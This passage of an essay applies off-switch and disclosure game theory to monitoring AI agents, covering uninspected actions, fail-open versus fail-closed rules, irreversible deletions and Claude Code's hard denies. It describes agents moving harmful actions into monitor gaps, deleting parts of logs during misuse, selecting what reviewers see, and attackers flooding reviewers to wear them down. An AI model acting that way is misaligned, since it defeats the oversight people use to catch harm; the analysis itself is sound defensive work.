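*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the second assumption. It proves that if the human's observations add nothing to the assistant's, some optimal policy never asks the human. In practice, a person may still reason better than the assistant from the same record.

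In one of their examples, an assistant has code that deletes files. The assistant knows whether the code is old or new, and only the human knows which version of the operating system is running. All four combinations are equally likely:

| Operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human can't tell which code it has. The human's best policy is then to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75, because the human can infer from being asked that the code is new.

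Something similar applies to escalation. If a company sends its reviewers only actions with missing evidence, each request warns them that evidence is missing. They lose that warning if the company also sends hundreds of routine actions. Garber and colleagues assume that both players want the same outcome, that the human reasons perfectly and that asking has no downside, so their result doesn't mean that an agent should decide for itself when to bypass people.

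### Disclosure games

The off-switch game assumes that the machine and the human have the same goal. Disclosure games cover situations where one side knows more and may want to hide what it knows.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller who knows how many apples are in a closed box. The seller can keep quiet about the number but can't lie. A buyer who hears nothing should assume the box is empty, because a seller with any apples would gain by mentioning them.

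Suppose equal numbers of agents' scripts have a 0.1%, 1% and 10% chance of being harmful. Each agent wants its script to run and can attach evidence that reveals the risk. If no agent attaches any, the monitor should treat every script as having the average risk, 3.7%. Agents with the safest scripts then gain by attaching evidence, which raises the average among the rest to 5.5%. Agents with 1% scripts now gain by doing the same. Only the 10% scripts are left without evidence, so the monitor can infer that a script without evidence has a 10% chance of being harmful.

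Auto mode's default rule for `rm -rf "$OLD"` is a small example of this idea, because it leaves the agent to supply the missing folder name.

The argument depends on strong conditions. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, points out that the buyer must be able to verify a claim such as "I have reported everything I know". *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) reviews two ways the argument fails. Disclosure may be costly, or the other side may be unsure whether there was anything to disclose. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) adds that full disclosure fails when nobody can prove a lack of evidence. In *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, product tests are sometimes inconclusive, so a seller with a bad result can stay silent and appear to have an inconclusive one.

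Agent logs often have the same problem. Suppose that 0.1% of sessions involve misuse, and the agent always deletes part of the log in those sessions. If ordinary faults damage 2% of the other logs, misuse accounts for only about 5% of incomplete logs. If the company reduces those faults to 0.1%, misuse accounts for about half, so an incomplete log becomes much stronger evidence of misuse.

People may not treat withheld information as a warning sign on their own. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) found in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* that many participants were not sceptical enough about withheld information unless they received repeated feedback. Reviewers of agents rarely get such feedback, so building suspicion into the software's rules is safer than relying on reviewers to be suspicious.

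### When an agent can choose what the monitor sees

So far, p for uninspected actions has been a fixed number. But if an agent or an attacker can choose what is visible, p depends on how the company treats uninspected actions.

In the company example, there are about 22.3 harmful actions a day. The monitor inspects 19.3 of them and misses one in ten of those. It can't inspect the other 3. The table shows how many harmful actions get through if they stay on their current routes, and how many if they all move to whichever route stops fewer of them.

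| Treatment of uninspected actions | Harmful actions stay put | Harmful actions take the easier route |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 4.9 | 22.3 |
| Ask a reviewer who catches 13.6% | 4.5 | 19.3 |
| Refuse | 1.9 | 2.2 |

Asking a reviewer hardly helps in the last column because harmful actions are still much more likely to succeed in the gap than under the monitor. To remove the incentive to use the gap, the company has to stop harmful actions there at least as often as the monitor stops them elsewhere, which is 90% of the time in this example.

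The last column is a worst case, since few agents will know where every gap is. But actions can shift into a gap without any plan to evade the monitor, as with the state-file edits in the tests by Ji and colleagues. Blocking a monitored route can also shift actions into a gap if the agent tries the next tool that works.

An attacker can also lower r by flooding the reviewer with harmless requests. In Turan's simulation, a guard that escalated 88% of routine actions let a malicious action through 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A guard that escalated 26% stopped it every time until the attacker had sent about 100 harmless actions. After that, its reviewer tired too, and by about 250 actions both guards were equally vulnerable.

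Even an assistant that shares the human's goal could have a reason to limit what the human sees. Garber and colleagues prove that extra information can lead to worse outcomes if the human ignores what they could infer from the assistant's decision to ask. Monitoring software should therefore collect the evidence itself rather than let the assistant decide what a reviewer sees.

### Failing open or failing closed

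Sometimes no evidence or reviewer is available in time, and the system has to either allow the action or stop it. Stopping it costs less on average when

p > b/(L + b)

With L at $10,000, the threshold is about 0.5% if wrongly stopping an action costs $50, and 4.8% if it costs $500. An uninspected action with a 1% chance of harm should therefore be stopped in the first case and allowed in the second.

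A temporary failure usually only delays the work, so b may be small. If the monitor will be back in ten minutes, an agent can wait to delete old files, but stopping a payment due in five minutes might cost a lot. The choice should therefore depend on the action, not on a single setting for the whole system.

Attackers can exploit either policy by overloading the monitor. This gets a harmful action through if the system fails open, and stops everyone's work if it fails closed. For an agent that can send money or delete data, stopped work is usually the smaller loss, and staff are more likely to notice it.

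The best argument against failing closed is that people may switch off a checker that stops too much. Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point used the mode that bypasses permission prompts or told it to stop asking about a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the bypass mode. Those figures are about permission prompts rather than monitor failures, but users who turn off a checker also lose its protection when it is working. This is a reason to make stopped actions easy to retry and to fail closed only on actions that could do serious harm.

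### Harm that nobody can undo

The expected-cost rule is least useful when the stakes are highest. Suppose an agent proposes to delete the only copy of a customer database, and a harmful deletion would cost the company $10 million. If a review costs $5 and catches 13.6% of harmful actions, asking is worthwhile whenever p, the probability of harm, is above about 1 in 272,000. To show with 95% confidence that p is lower than that, the company would need about 815,000 comparable cases without harm.

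The company clearly should ask in this case, but asking is not enough, because the reviewer would still let through 86.4% of the harmful deletions. Adding a second reviewer with the same catch rate and independent mistakes would reduce that only to about 75%.

A worst-case rule chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad, so it doesn't require an estimate of p. Here it would mean refusing the deletion, since refusing can't lose $10 million. If the company applied it to everything, most of its agents' work would stop, because almost any action could conceivably do more harm than refusing it.

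A more practical rule is to pick the choice with the smaller maximum regret, where regret is the extra cost compared with the better choice. Suppose the probability of harm, p, is between 0.01% and 5%, the loss from harm, L, is $10,000, and the cost of refusing, b, is $50. If p is 5%, allowing the action costs about $450 more than refusing it. If p is 0.01%, refusing costs about $49 more than allowing it, so the rule favors refusing. If refusing cost $2,000, allowing would be better throughout the range. The rule still needs an upper limit on p, which is hard to justify when an attacker can choose what the monitor sees.

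For a short list of irreversible actions, a fixed rule is probably better than either calculation. Claude Code has a category of "hard denies", which includes sending code or passwords to an outside address, and organisations can add their own rules. The classifier is designed never to approve these actions, even if the user asks for them. Users who want such an action have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Either step takes more deliberate effort than approving another prompt, though it doesn't guarantee a good decision.

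The company can often reduce the loss as well. If software keeps a copy of the database that the agent can't delete, and checks that the copy can be restored, the company might lose a few hours of work to a mistaken deletion instead of $10 million. A backup can't recall data that an agent has sent outside the company, so the system has to get the missing evidence before it allows those actions, or refuse them.
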